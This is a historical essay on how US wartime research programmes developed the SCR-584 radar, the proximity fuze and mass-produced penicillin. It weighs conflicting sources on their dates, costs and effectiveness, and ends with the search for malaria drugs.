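At the start of the war, anti-aircraft gunners found planes at night by listening through large horns. Because sound travels slowly, the plane had moved on by the time they heard it. They then searched that part of the sky with a searchlight and, if they caught the plane in its beam, measured its position with telescopes and optical range finders. The Army's long-wave radar was an improvement, but its beam was too broad to ever aim the guns accurately.

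The Radiation Laboratory took up the problem in late 1940 and chose an ambitious design in which the antenna would follow a plane by itself. At a wavelength of 10 cm, a dish 1.8 metres across, the size the Army eventually used, produces a beam about 3 degrees wide, which is far too broad for aiming a gun. To solve this, Loomis suggested conical scan, in which the beam points slightly to one side of the direction the dish faces and rotates rapidly, tracing out a cone. If the plane is off-centre, its echo is stronger whenever the beam swings towards it, and motors turn the dish until the echo is steady, which means the plane is in the exact centre.

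The National Defense Research Committee dates the first automatic tracking, on the roof at MIT, to March 1941. Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) gives May, when the radar kept a movie camera pointed at an aeroplane. The earlier date may refer to an incomplete version. Around the end of 1941 the laboratory had a set in a truck, and the Army's Coast Artillery Board tested it in February 1942. It located targets to within 0.06 degrees in angle (about 10 metres at 10 km) and 20 yards in range. Accuracy in service was closer to 0.1 degrees.

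By April the radar was working with a Bell Laboratories computer that calculated where to aim the guns. The Army named the radar the SCR-584, and General Electric and Westinghouse manufactured it. According to the online encyclopedia article *SCR 584 radar*, an order for more than 1,200 systems came the day after a full demonstration, but the first operational unit did not arrive until May 1943, and administrative problems then delayed delivery to troops at the front. If those dates are right, going from an accepted prototype to a delivered set took about as long as the research behind the prototype.

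The radar-guided guns performed well at the Anzio beachhead in Italy in early 1944. That summer they defended England against the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft carrying a bomb. One Sunday in late August, 105 V-1s crossed the English coast heading for London, and only three arrived. British crews did most of the shooting, but the head of Britain's anti-aircraft command asked for every American set that could be spared. Fighters, balloons and bombing raids on the launch sites also helped. Bush credited the proximity fuze with ending the V-1 attack on London. The radar, the computer and the fuze worked together, so the results cannot show how much each contributed.

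### Working with users

In 1943 the laboratory opened a British branch at Great Malvern, near the main British centre for airborne radar. It set up a service base in Paris after the city was liberated. Its staff repaired sets, trained operators and helped officers plan tactics, sometimes under fire. They also sent requests for new equipment and modifications back to MIT.

Forces in the field often used radar for purposes its designers had not planned. The laboratory conceived its most powerful set, Microwave Early Warning, in 1942, when Americans feared Japanese attacks on the West Coast. On D-Day, one of these sets on the coast of Devon directed fighters over France. The SCR-584 also helped guide friendly aircraft.

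Another important use was bombing through cloud. Water reflects little of the beam back to the aircraft and towns reflect a great deal, so a bomber's radar could draw a rough map of the ground. Baxter praises the results and says radar bombing kept up the pressure on Germany in bad weather, but the National Defense Research Committee concedes that it never came close to the accuracy of bombing by sight.

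### Jamming enemy radar

Germany had radar too, and in February 1942 two German battleships and a heavy cruiser escaped from the French port of Brest through the English Channel, helped by bad weather and transmitters that jammed British radar. Even a fairly weak transmitter can drown out a radar echo at long range, because the jamming signal travels only one way while the radar signal has to travel out and back. But the jammer needs to know which frequency the enemy is using.

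Soon after Pearl Harbor, the US Navy asked the NDRC for jammers and for search receivers, which find enemy radar signals. Frederick Terman, the head of electrical engineering at Stanford, began the work at the Radiation Laboratory. OSRD soon moved it to Harvard under a separate contract, partly for secrecy and partly because a group whose aim was to defeat radar needed its own identity. Terman's team could use what the Radiation Laboratory learned but did not pass information back. The team had to prepare for five main types of German radar and any that might appear at higher frequencies.

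The Harvard group, which became the Radio Research Laboratory, peaked at 810 staff in August 1944, of whom 212 were technical. Physicists were very scarce by then, so the laboratory recruited television engineers from the Columbia Broadcasting System and retrained some chemists and biologists. More than half of its technical staff were amateur radio operators. By 1945 the US military had bought about $300 million of jamming equipment.

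### What the programme produced

By July 1945 manufacturers had delivered about $3 billion of radar to the services according to Baxter, or $2.7 billion according to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy. The NDRC had helped to develop more than half of it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre founded later at the university, attributes $1.5 billion of production to the Radiation Laboratory's designs. OSRD allocated $141 million to its radar division, far less than the cost of the equipment that resulted.

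The number of radar systems depends on what one counts. Baxter gives about 150, while the National Defense Research Committee counts some 100 types in use or nearly ready when the war ended. Some came too late to matter. The laboratory put great effort into radar for aiming aircraft guns, for example, but the Allies destroyed the German and Japanese air forces largely without it.

### Why one laboratory?

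About 80 percent of the radar division's contract money went to the Radiation Laboratory. Gross and Sampat say the money was concentrated there because the parts of a radar set depend on one another, which makes the work hard to divide among separate groups. When the laboratory moved from 10 cm to 3 cm waves, for instance, it had to develop new magnetrons, receivers and waveguides (the hollow metal pipes that carry microwaves inside a set) that worked together at the new wavelength.

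The state of the science also shaped the radar programme. Physicists already understood how to send and receive radio waves, and the magnetron had removed the main obstacle. The remaining work was largely to improve a working design, and each new version benefited from experience with the one before. Uranium research had no working design to improve, so OSRD backed five rival methods.

As the laboratory grew, some people in the NDRC wanted to divide it among several universities. The committee refused because it thought separate laboratories would be less efficient and make security and coordination harder. Guerlac thought basic research was easier to disperse, and OSRD did place some of it elsewhere. Columbia University had its own microwave laboratory under the physicist I. I. Rabi, and about twenty other institutions had smaller contracts. The Radiation Laboratory assigned a staff member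 to each of these smaller contractors as a liaison.

The case for a single laboratory is plausible, but it comes largely from people who took part, and there was no divided programme to compare it with. Radar research was also less concentrated than the size of the MIT laboratory suggests. While MIT worked on the SCR-584, a Canadian laboratory developed another gun-aiming radar along established British lines, and Bell Laboratories worked on a microwave set as a backup. These alternatives made it less risky for MIT to pursue automatic tracking.

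## How did the proximity fuze programme work?

Gunners could locate a plane with radar, but a shell still had to explode close enough to damage it. A fuze is the device that sets off a shell's explosive, and in 1940 anti-aircraft gunners had two kinds. A contact fuze went off only if the shell hit the plane. A time fuze went off a set number of seconds after firing, so the crew had to predict how far away the plane would be when the shell arrived.

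Small errors in that prediction made the shell useless. The 5-inch gun, the US Navy's main long-range anti-aircraft weapon, fired a shell that took 13 seconds to travel 7,500 yards, according to the U.S. Navy's *Antiaircraft Action Summary* (1945). In that time, a plane flying at 300 miles per hour covers more than a mile. The shell left the gun at about 2,600 feet per second, and at that speed an error of a tenth of a second moved the burst by 260 feet. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who commanded destroyers in the Solomon Islands, recalled in an account published by HistoryNet that time fuzes brought down planes at night only "by accident".

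A proximity fuze detects a nearby plane and sets off the shell, so gunners do not have to predict the distance. They still have to aim well enough for the shell to pass near the plane. The U.S. Navy calculated that a twin-engined bomber flying head-on offered a target of 90 square feet to a 40 mm shell with a contact fuze, but 3,900 square feet to a 5-inch shell with a late-war proximity fuze, even if about a third of the fuzes failed.

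### Inside the fuze

The fuze fitted into the nose of the shell and contained a small radio transmitter and receiver, an amplifier, a battery and a chain of small explosive charges. The transmitter sent out a continuous wave instead of pulses, and a nearby plane reflected some of it.

As the shell approached the plane, the echo moved in and out of step with the outgoing wave. The two waves reinforced each other when they were in step and partly cancelled when they were not, so the signal in the fuze rose and fell regularly. The radio wavelength was about 1.5 metres, so the signal went through one cycle each time the gap closed by 0.75 metres. A shell closing at 600 metres per second therefore produced about 800 cycles per second.

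The ripple grew stronger as the shell approached, and the amplifier enlarged it. According to *APL and the VT Fuze*, a 1962 history from the laboratory that developed the device, it became strong enough at about 70 feet to trigger a thyratron, a gas-filled tube that acts as a switch. The thyratron released electricity stored in a condenser into a small electrical detonator. The detonator set off a standard fuze, which in turn set off the main charge. (VT, for "variable time", was a cover name that gave no hint of how the fuze worked.)

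The shell also had to burst at the correct angle to the plane, because its fragments flew out in a band. Researchers at the University of Michigan measured how small model planes reflected the waves. In New Mexico, another team hung full-size models between two 250-foot wooden towers and fired shells past them. The designers then adjusted the fuze to go off when the fragments were likely to hit.

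A fuze that went off too early could kill the gun crew, so the designers set a limit of one burst at the muzzle per million rounds. One safeguard was a switch about a quarter of an inch wide, filled with mercury that shorted the firing circuit. After the gun fired, the spin of the shell forced the mercury out through a porous wall. The safety devices kept the fuze from working for the first 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, when the shell had travelled roughly 800 to 1,300 feet.

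The designers also developed a self-destruct mechanism to explode shells that missed, so they would not endanger friendly ships or fall into enemy hands. The U.S. Navy reported in October 1945 that it was still adding the mechanism to its fuzes, so many of the shells it fired during the war probably lacked it.

### Surviving the gun

The physics of the fuze was simple, but its parts, including vacuum tubes made of glass and fine wire, had to survive being fired from a gun. Henry Porter, in *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes* (1983), puts the acceleration at 15,000 times that of gravity (15,000 g). The naval weapons website NavWeaps gives 20,000 g for the 5-inch gun, and a spin of 25,000 revolutions per minute. At 15,000 g, a part weighing one gram presses on its support like a 15-kilogram weight.

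Porter, an early member of the team, remembers that most people thought such a fuze impossible to make by the million. They preferred to develop one for rockets, which accelerate more gently, and accept a less effective weapon. Merle Tuve, the physicist in charge, and his colleague Richard Roberts began by testing that assumption. They dropped small hearing-aid tubes and found them very strong in some directions. One survived more than 20,000 g in a centrifuge borrowed from the University of Virginia.

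The team then fired components straight up from a small gun on a farm in Virginia and dug them out of the ground with posthole diggers. To measure the acceleration, they put a copper ball under a steel cylinder in the shell and checked how much the ball had flattened. They set the parts in wax, and later in clear plastic so that they could see what had moved. Manufacturers made the tubes smaller, which also made them tougher. R. D. Mindlin, an engineer who had just investigated the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, worked out how to calculate whether a tube's wire grid would hold.

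Batteries were a separate problem. The first fuzes used dry batteries two inches wide, which lost their charge in storage and were too big for any shell smaller than 5 inches. The National Carbon Company proposed a battery that held its liquid in a glass container. The shock of firing broke the glass, and the liquid flowed between the plates and started the current. The new battery kept well and was small enough for 3-inch shells.

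At the height of testing, the team often fired and recovered more than 600 rounds a day. On its record day, it fired 785 and recovered 770. Engineers examined a batch of recovered fuzes, telephoned changes to the factory, and had new fuzes ready to fire two days after the batch came back from the test field.

### Section T

The NDRC set up Section T, named after Tuve's initial, in August 1940 as part of its armour and ordnance division. The group worked at the Carnegie Institution's Department of Terrestrial Magnetism in Washington, where Tuve was on the staff. It considered fuzes triggered by light, sound, static electricity, radio or a signal sent from the ground.

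British researchers began work on proximity fuzes in 1939. Section T already existed when the Tizard mission reached Washington in September 1940, although Kolakowski, in *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History*, traces the American programme to that mission. The mission shared British circuits and test results, but a history of Navy electronics on the website Early Radio History describes British progress up to then as unsatisfactory. The British had tried the fuze in rockets, and Section T did most of the work of making it survive being fired from a gun.

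In 1941 Section T concentrated on radio fuzes for shells, and the National Bureau of Standards took over fuzes for bombs and rockets. That July, Section T fired ten shell fuzes at the Navy's proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia. Porter remembers several duds and a few premature explosions before one fuze went off as it neared the water.

Only half the proximity fuzes had to work for production to start. Time fuzes worked 90 to 95 percent of the time, according to NavWeaps, but they usually went off in the wrong place, so a less reliable fuze that burst near the plane was still a better weapon. In a test over water in January 1942, 52 percent of the proximity fuzes worked, and the Navy accepted the result. Its Bureau of Ordnance had ordered 500 from the Crosley Corporation, a Cincinnati manufacturer, the month before. Starting production early saved months, though it risked wasting money on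 a bad design.

The group soon outgrew the Carnegie laboratory. On 10 March 1942 OSRD signed a contract with Johns Hopkins University for a new central laboratory, which Tuve named the Applied Physics Laboratory. It opened in a converted garage in Silver Spring, Maryland, and grew from 100 staff in 1942 to 700 in 1944. Section T also left the NDRC and began reporting directly to OSRD's director.

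In *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze*, Allard attributes the group's success partly to this independence. The people who understood the technical work could also spend money, and one organization was responsible for everything from research to testing and quality control. Tuve demanded "constant and unsolicited" advice from officers because he thought it absurd to expect civilians to foresee every military requirement. The Navy assigned Commander William Parsons, an ordnance specialist who was closely involved in the work. Allard contrasts this arrangement with Germany's, where competing groups divided up similar projects. But he was writing in the laboratory's own journal, and a successful programme is likely to look well organized in retrospect.

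### Making 22 million

The tubes were the hardest part to mass-produce. Between 1940 and 1942, Section T set five companies to work in parallel on designing and making them. In a 1944 letter, Tuve wrote that all five produced tubes tough enough for a working fuze. One company spent large sums on pilot production lines but never got beyond laboratory quantities. Two others never exceeded 4,000 and 20,000 tubes a day, respectively. A fourth made two million, but they performed so poorly that production stopped. The fifth was making 260,000 a day by September 1944. Nobody could have picked it from laboratory tests alone, because those tests showed only whether a tube was tough, not whether a factory could make it quickly.

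Five companies assembled the fuzes: Crosley, Sylvania, RCA, Eastman Kodak and McQuay-Norris. More than 2,000 suppliers and subsuppliers provided materials and parts. Section T's staff inspected the factories and, according to Defense Media Network, shut several down when the components were not good enough. Aircraft carried daily samples to Dahlgren for testing.

The armed services made production harder by frequently changing how many fuzes they wanted. They also needed 30 different models, because their guns varied in size, speed and spin. Even so, output rose from about 500 a day in September 1942 to some 70,000 a day in the last months of the war. The total reached 22,073,481 by 14 August 1945.

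OSRD's contracts for the fuze came to $26.4 million. According to Kolakowski, production cost about $1 billion, which was nearly 40 times as much and almost twice what OSRD spent on all its research. The price of a fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945.

### Secrecy and first use

The Navy tested the fuze against radio-controlled planes in Chesapeake Bay on 12 August 1942. According to the laboratory's history, the cruiser *Cleveland* destroyed all three planes with four bursts on the first day. Porter, writing four decades later, remembered a second day of firing and "less than a dozen" fuzes. Either result was impressive, and the Navy then began quantity production.

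The Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint American and British military command, did not want the fuze used anywhere an unexploded shell might land on the ground. They feared the enemy would find one and copy it, or learn to jam it. Ships therefore received the fuze first, and those in the Pacific got it before those in the Atlantic and Mediterranean, because the Germans were more likely than the Japanese to have equipment that could pick up the fuze's radio signals.

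Parsons took the first 5,000 shells to the Pacific, along with three scientists from the laboratory whom the Navy had made officers. On 5 January 1943 the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive-bomber near Guadalcanal, the first plane destroyed by a proximity fuze.

### How much did it help at sea?

The U.S. Navy counted how many 5-inch shells its ships fired for each plane they shot down:

| Year | Time fuze | Proximity fuze |
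|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 252 | not in use |
| 1943 | 508 | 155 |
| 1944 | 1,157 | 421 |
| 1945 | 627 | 366 |
| Whole war | 654 | 340 |

The 1943 figures are slightly off, since the Navy's own totals of shells and planes for that year give 592 and 150.

Comparing the proximity and time fuzes within the same year is better than comparing 1942 with later years, because the fleet fired both with broadly the same equipment. On that basis, the proximity fuze needed between about a third and three-fifths as many shells, though crews may have used the two kinds against different targets. A comparison across years would make the proximity fuze look worse than the time fuze, but conditions changed after 1942. Ships opened fire at longer range, more attacks came at night, and more ships fired at each plane. Ships also gained radar for aiming and better directors, the instruments that calculate where to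 point a gun.

The proximity fuze's advantage also depended on the type of attack. A wartime study of carrier groups from October 1944 to March 1945, which NavWeaps reproduces, found that ships fired about 1,000 time-fuzed shells or 200 proximity-fuzed shells for each suicide plane they shot down. For other planes, the figures were 1,000 and 550. A suicide plane closed so fast that the time setting was out of date almost as soon as the gun fired. William O'Neil, chief scientist of the Center for Naval Analyses, considers these among the better figures available but says he "would not bet the farm" on any of them.

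The Navy estimated that proximity fuzes were about three times as effective as time fuzes. That is a reasonable middle figure, but the fuze's effect cannot be entirely separated from that of improvements in gun control. Naval Gazing's *The Proximity Fuze Part 2* (2020) explains that, because proximity fuzes needed no setting, ships could aim 5-inch guns with small, simple directors and engage more planes at once. Shells with proximity fuzes accounted for only about 15 percent of the planes shot down by ships' guns, while the 40 mm gun, which used contact fuzes, accounted for 33 percent.

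### Flying bombs and ground troops

In the summer of 1944, British guns along the coast used the fuze against V-1 flying bombs. Shells that failed there fell into the sea, so using them did not break the secrecy rule. Naval Gazing reports that the guns' success rate against V-1s rose from 17 percent in June to 74 percent in late August. The SCR-584 radar and its computer also contributed, and there is no comparison of proximity and time fuzes against V-1s like the one for the Navy. A V-1 also flew a straight, steady course, which should have made time fuzes easier to set than against a suicide plane. No gun of the time could stop a V-2 rocket, which fell faster than sound, so Kolakowski must be wrong to credit the fuze with stopping V-2s as well.

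The Army wanted the fuze for a different purpose, hitting troops in trenches and foxholes with fragments from shells that burst above the ground. Gunners using time fuzes usually needed an observer to correct the height of the burst, but a proximity fuze could detect the ground by itself, even at night or in fog. In trials at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, pine boards stood in for soldiers in shallow holes, and the holes gave little protection against shells bursting 50 to 100 feet up. About 80 percent of the fuzes worked.

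The Army had asked for a million fuzes in September 1942, but its artillery could not fire them at ground troops in Europe until December 1944. Secrecy was part of the reason, but the laboratory also had to develop new models for the Army's guns. The Allies had planned to release the fuze for general use on Christmas Day, but when Germany attacked in the Ardennes on 16 December, they released the anti-aircraft version immediately and the artillery version two days later.

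General George Patton's claim that the "funny fuze" won the Battle of the Bulge is an exaggeration, at least for the first two weeks, when the German advance was most dangerous. Porter also writes of massive use in the battle, but the Army's official history, as Naval Gazing summarizes it, records only limited use before January 1945, mostly when poor visibility ruled out time fuzes.

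## How did penicillin reach mass production?

According to Gross and Sampat, infectious disease was the most important medical problem the US military faced in the war. Doctors already had the sulfa drugs German chemists had developed, which worked against many bacteria. But these drugs could be toxic and were of little use for many battlefield conditions. Penicillin looked much better, and by 1941 scientists had good evidence that it worked. As with the proximity fuze, the main difficulty was making it in quantity, and nobody could produce enough to treat more than a handful of patients.

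### Penicillin in 1941

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that no bacteria were growing near a mould that had contaminated one of his dishes. The mould, a rare strain of *Penicillium notatum*, released a substance, penicillin, that killed many harmful bacteria and did not seem to poison laboratory animals. But Fleming could not extract the penicillin from the liquid in which the mould grew. The liquid contained very little of it and soon lost its strength. *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry* (Costello 1966) quotes Fleming's view in 1940 that the trouble of making penicillin "seemed not worthwhile". For a decade, bacteriologists used it mainly to separate one kind of bacteria from another.

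In 1939 a team at Oxford University led by Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began trying to purify penicillin. The biochemist Norman Heatley found a way to draw it out of the liquid the mold grew in, into a solvent, and then back into water. In 1940 the team showed that penicillin protected mice from a deadly infection. In February 1941 they gave it to a 43-year-old policeman with huge abscesses on his face and in his lungs. He improved greatly within days, but the supply ran out and he died. The team then treated mostly children, who needed smaller doses.

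The Oxford scientists had to run their laboratory like a factory to get even this much. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* says they grew the mould in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins, and processed up to 500 litres of liquid a week. Costello estimates that turning Fleming's discovery into a workable drug cost only about $75,000. British chemical companies were busy with war work, so Florey and Heatley went to the United States in the summer of 1941 to look for a manufacturer, with support from the Rockefeller Foundation.

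### Why yield was the obstacle

The mould releases penicillin into the sugary broth it feeds on. Even in 1944, after yields had improved greatly, pure penicillin made up only 0.002 to 0.006 percent of the broth, according to Time's *Penicillin Production*. Purification could then destroy up to two-thirds of the penicillin, which breaks down easily, especially when warm.

Early samples were so impure that scientists measured penicillin in units, based on how well a sample stopped bacteria from growing, instead of by weight. Baxter put the average treatment at about a million units. Costello, drawing on a 1958 Federal Trade Commission report, says that a million units took about 210 litres of broth between 1939 and 1943. At that rate, Oxford's 500 litres a week would have treated two or three people.

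Penicillin production was hard to increase because of how the mould was grown. The mould needs air, so the Oxford team grew it on the surface of shallow pans of broth. Workers had to fill each pan, add the mould, check it for contamination and harvest it about ten days later. Doubling production required twice as many pans and about twice as much labour.

### Raising the yield

Charles Thom, a mould expert at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), helped direct the visitors to the department's Northern Regional Research Laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. They arrived on 14 July 1941, and the laboratory started work the next day, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin Opening the Era of Antibiotics*. Heatley stayed to teach the staff what the Oxford team had learned.

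The Peoria laboratory had been looking for uses for corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, and tried it in nearly all its work with moulds. When Andrew Moyer, its specialist in mould nutrition, added some to the penicillin broth, the yield rose tenfold. He also replaced Oxford's ordinary sugar with milk sugar, which doubled the yield again, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service. Later the laboratory added phenylacetic acid, which the mould builds into the penicillin molecule.

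Researchers also looked for a better mould. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, only one of the 1,000 *Penicillium* strains in Thom's collection, apart from Fleming's, made any penicillin. The laboratory received soil samples from around the world, but the best mould came from a rotting cantaloupe in a Peoria fruit market. It produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's strain. Scientists at the Carnegie Institution then exposed the cantaloupe mould to X-rays and found a mutant that produced about twice as much. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin used ultraviolet light to produce another mutant that roughly doubled the yield again.

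Together, these gains multiply to about a 480-fold improvement. Costello's figures give a similar total. By 1945 a million units took half a litre of broth, about one 420th of the earlier amount. The match is partly luck, since researchers measured the individual gains under different conditions, but it shows that no single discovery solved the problem. Without the better strains, for example, a million units would have needed more than 10 litres of broth.

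### From pans to tanks

Robert Coghill, who ran the Peoria laboratory's fermentation division, suggested at his first meeting with Florey that the mould might grow throughout a deep tank if workers stirred the broth and pumped air through it. Companies already grew other moulds in large vats to make citric acid for soft drinks and canned food. Pfizer, then a small New York company, had started making citric acid from a mould in 1919, after the First World War disrupted exports of Italian citrus fruit, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*.

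Florey's strain produced only traces of penicillin when it grew below the surface, which was the obstacle to mass production. Kenneth Raper's group at Peoria tested other strains until it found one that produced an acceptable amount. A strain from a cantaloupe, and mutants of that strain, produced even more.

Companies then had to make the process work on a large scale. Air bubbling through corn steep liquor caused severe foaming, which Squibb solved with a chemical that broke up the foam. The tanks also needed new cooling and stirring systems, and the stirring had to be gentle because the mould stopped making penicillin if its fine threads broke. Contamination was a greater danger, since stray bacteria could destroy all the penicillin in a batch within three hours, and a tank held thousands of litres of broth rather than the single litre in a flask.

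A 10,000-gallon deep tank held as much broth as about 38,000 one-litre flasks, and a few skilled workers could run it. The tank method also cut the shortest growing time from six days to three. In August 1943 Pfizer tried a 2,000-gallon tank, which soon made half the company's penicillin. The company then bought a nearby ice factory, converted it in five months, and opened it on 1 March 1944 as the first commercial plant to make penicillin in deep tanks on a large scale.

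### Who did what

After Peoria, Florey visited several drug companies. Merck, Squibb and Lilly had done some research on penicillin and Pfizer was considering it, but none was ready to manufacture the drug. Florey then went to see his old friend A. N. Richards, who led OSRD's medical branch, CMR. Richards trusted Florey's judgment and promised to do everything possible to speed up production.

Richards brought Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle together in October 1941 and again in December, ten days after Pearl Harbor. At the December meeting, Coghill reported the results with corn steep liquor. George Merck, who had been pessimistic, said that if his laboratory could confirm the results, industry would make the kilogram of penicillin that Florey wanted.

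Gross and Sampat describe CMR as a broker. It passed technical information between companies, found academics to test their samples, and negotiated waivers from the antitrust laws, which might otherwise have stopped competitors from cooperating. CMR did not pay the companies to develop ways of manufacturing penicillin. They joined for patriotic reasons, to protect their reputations, or to avoid falling behind their rivals. They had little prospect of a strong patent, since penicillin was already a known substance. The Department of Agriculture held key patents on the deep-tank process and later licensed them for free to any qualified company.

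CMR was only partly successful as a broker between the companies. They had agreed to keep CMR informed, but it needed their permission to pass on what they told it. In August 1943 Richards complained to Bush that only two of seven companies, Merck and Squibb, were fully sharing their findings with each other. Pfizer shared some of its results with Merck.

In 1943 the War Production Board (WPB), which controlled scarce industrial materials, took responsibility for expanding penicillin production. It examined more than 175 companies and chose 21, although Gross and Sampat give the number as 20. These companies got top priority for building materials and equipment. The WPB also provided technical advice and some money, and the federal Defense Plant Corporation helped with construction. According to Time, the plants had cost about $20 million by mid-1944. That is more than 250 times Costello's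 estimate of the amount spent on the research that made penicillin a workable drug.

OSRD deserves part of the credit it often gets for penicillin. Its Committee on Medical Research got the companies started and organized the medical trials. But the Peoria laboratory belonged to the Department of Agriculture, and the companies paid for much of the development. Gross and Sampat conclude that the committee played a smaller role in manufacturing than the War Production Board.

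### Trials and rationing

In March 1942 Ann Miller, a patient in New Haven, Connecticut, became the first person treated with penicillin made under OSRD's programme, and she recovered from a severe blood infection. By June there was enough for only ten more patients. The companies had agreed that CMR should organize the trials while the drug was scarce, and they supplied it free at first and later at cost. A committee of the National Research Council sent it to hospitals, which had to return a detailed report on each patient. By the end the committee had reports on more than 10,000 people.

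Chester Keefer, the Boston doctor who chaired the committee, also had to ration penicillin for civilians. He allowed it only when other treatments had failed, despite pleas from patients' families and friends. This rule was harsh, but it made the results easier to interpret, because penicillin was the likely reason when a patient recovered after everything else had failed. The trials showed that it worked against streptococcal and staphylococcal infections, gonorrhoea, infected wounds and syphilis.

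The armed forces had priority for penicillin. According to HistoryNet, airmen of the Eighth Air Force were the first to benefit, and the Army received 85 percent of American output by 1944. The government allowed limited sales to civilian hospitals in mid-1944. Ordinary pharmacies had to wait until 15 March 1945.

### Output and price

The table combines monthly figures from Gross and Sampat and Time with yearly totals from the American Chemical Society and HistoryNet, which differ slightly for 1944 and 1945. The last column assumes one million units per patient.

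| Period | US output (units) | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| May 1943 | about 400 million | 400 |
| All of 1943 | 21 billion | 21,000 |
| May 1944 | 100 billion | 100,000 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| All of 1944 | about 1.65 trillion | 1.65 million |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | 650,000 |
| All of 1945 | about 7 trillion | 7 million |

The patient numbers are rough because doses varied with the disease. In 1944, treating a severe blood infection took about a million units of penicillin, while gonorrhoea took 150,000.

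Gross and Sampat also report output of 425 million units in December 1943, a figure that seems to come from Baxter. The date must be wrong, because output rose throughout the year and a December figure of 425 million would limit the year's total to 5.1 billion units. The American Chemical Society and HistoryNet both give 21 billion. The figure is probably from mid-1943, since it is close to the 400 million that Time's comparison implies for May. HistoryNet adds that companies made as much penicillin in July as in the previous six months combined. Most of the 21 billion units must therefore have been made in the last five months of the year, and December's output was probably several billion.

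Gross and Sampat must be wrong that there was enough penicillin by 1943 for Allied troops and civilians. The United States made about 29 pounds of it in total that year. In June 1944 Time reported that production was still far behind demand, because doctors were finding new uses for the drug faster than companies could expand output. Florey thought that by D-Day there was enough to treat all the severe British and American casualties, and he credited American manufacturers.

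The price fell as output rose. In 1943 penicillin cost $20 per 100,000 units, or $200 for a typical treatment of a million units. The same treatment cost $35 by mid-1944, less than $10 by the end of the war, and less than $1 in 1949.

### The attempt at synthesis

While some researchers tried to get more penicillin out of mould, CMR also supported a search for a way to make it from simpler chemicals, because nobody knew in 1941 whether mould could ever yield enough for an army.

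The companies had their own reasons to prefer synthesis. Merck had seen synthetic vitamin B make extraction from natural sources obsolete, and it expected the same with penicillin. A company that built a large fermentation plant might therefore lose its investment. Costello thinks patents mattered more. A company could hope to patent a synthetic product and the process for making it, but it could not patent natural penicillin.

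Nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture took part in the synthesis programme. CMR offered to pay the companies, but they chose to use their own money, which Costello thinks gave them a stronger claim to any patents. The contracts therefore existed mainly to make the companies exchange their findings with one another through OSRD, which could decide who received the resulting patents and require the owners to license them for a reasonable fee.

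Costello believes that the companies had little choice but to sign. The WPB could have denied them scarce equipment on OSRD's advice, and OSRD would share useful results from British and university laboratories only with companies that signed. According to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*, a postwar international agreement divided the patent rights among the companies and gave the American and British governments free licences.

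Some scientists had promised results within months, but they did not find a practical method of synthesis during the war. Chemists needed to know penicillin's structure to build the molecule, and they did not establish it until 1945. At the molecule's centre is a ring of four atoms that breaks open easily, so many ordinary reactions destroy penicillin. Gross and Sampat, citing the historian John Swann, also blame poor communication between the British and American groups and a shortage of penicillin for experiments. OSRD ended the programme once the fermentation plants were producing enough.

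The search for synthetic penicillin may also have delayed production of natural penicillin. Gross and Sampat cite the historian Peter Neushul's claim that companies hesitated to build fermentation plants because CMR might succeed in synthesizing the drug. The evidence is suggestive. When Florey asked the Connaught Laboratories in Toronto to make penicillin in 1941, the director refused partly because he expected chemists to synthesize it soon. The laboratory did not begin mass production until the Canadian government asked it to in 1943.

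Four companies had the Oxford research and details of the deep-tank process by December 1941, but there was not enough penicillin for limited civilian sales until June 1944. Costello argues that the companies put their research effort into synthesis because it offered patents. This was probably one cause of the delay, but the best mould strain was also not found until 1943, and engineers still had to solve the problems of foaming, cooling and contamination. Some companies pursued both methods. Pfizer had a synthesis contract and still opened the first large deep-tank plant.

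To test whether the synthesis programme had at least helped research, Costello counted the antibiotic patents that companies received between 1942 and 1956. Seven companies in the programme averaged 47 each, and three outside it averaged about 53. He concludes that the programme did not produce much new knowledge, but the comparison includes too few companies to show this. The seven companies' totals ranged from 10 to 111, so their average depends heavily on which companies he included.

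Swann is more positive, arguing that the wartime work led to several important semi-synthetic penicillins in the 1950s. To make these, chemists let the mould produce the core of the molecule and then attach different chemical groups to it, which can change how the drug behaves. John Sheehan, a chemist at MIT, found the first practical way to synthesize penicillin V after nine years of work. Along the way he made a compound that became the starting point for hundreds of new penicillins.

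## Where did the wartime effort fall short, and what did it cost?

OSRD's searches for synthetic penicillin and a new malaria drug both produced results too late for the war. Its medical branch, CMR, ran the malaria search on a large scale, but the drug that protected the troops was a German one already on sale in the United States before the war.

### Malaria

Malaria was disappearing from the United States by the early 1930s, but much of the war took place in regions where it was common. General Douglas MacArthur complained that for every division facing the enemy, he had to count on a second in hospital with malaria and a third recovering from it. The usual treatment, quinine from the bark of the cinchona tree, worked but could cause nausea, blurred vision and ringing in the ears. In 1942 Japan seized Java and cut off nearly all of the American supply of quinine.

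The obvious substitute for quinine was atabrine. The German company I.G. Farben had developed it between the wars, partly because an Allied blockade had cut off Germany's quinine supply in the First World War. American manufacturers used slightly different materials and methods, and their version had side effects including stomach trouble, discoloured skin and a loss of virility. Soldiers were reluctant to take it, and generals did not want to force them.

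CMR did not know whether the side effects came from the drug itself or from the way American factories made it, so it paid for research on that question and for a search for alternatives. Chemists at universities and companies supplied compounds, biologists screened them in animals, and doctors tried the most promising on people. A board with members from CMR, the National Research Council, the Army and the Navy set the priorities. According to Gross and Sampat, CMR supported tests of over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. CMR's human trials of malaria drugs and an influenza vaccine sometimes used prisoners and institutionalized people, which today's rules forbid.

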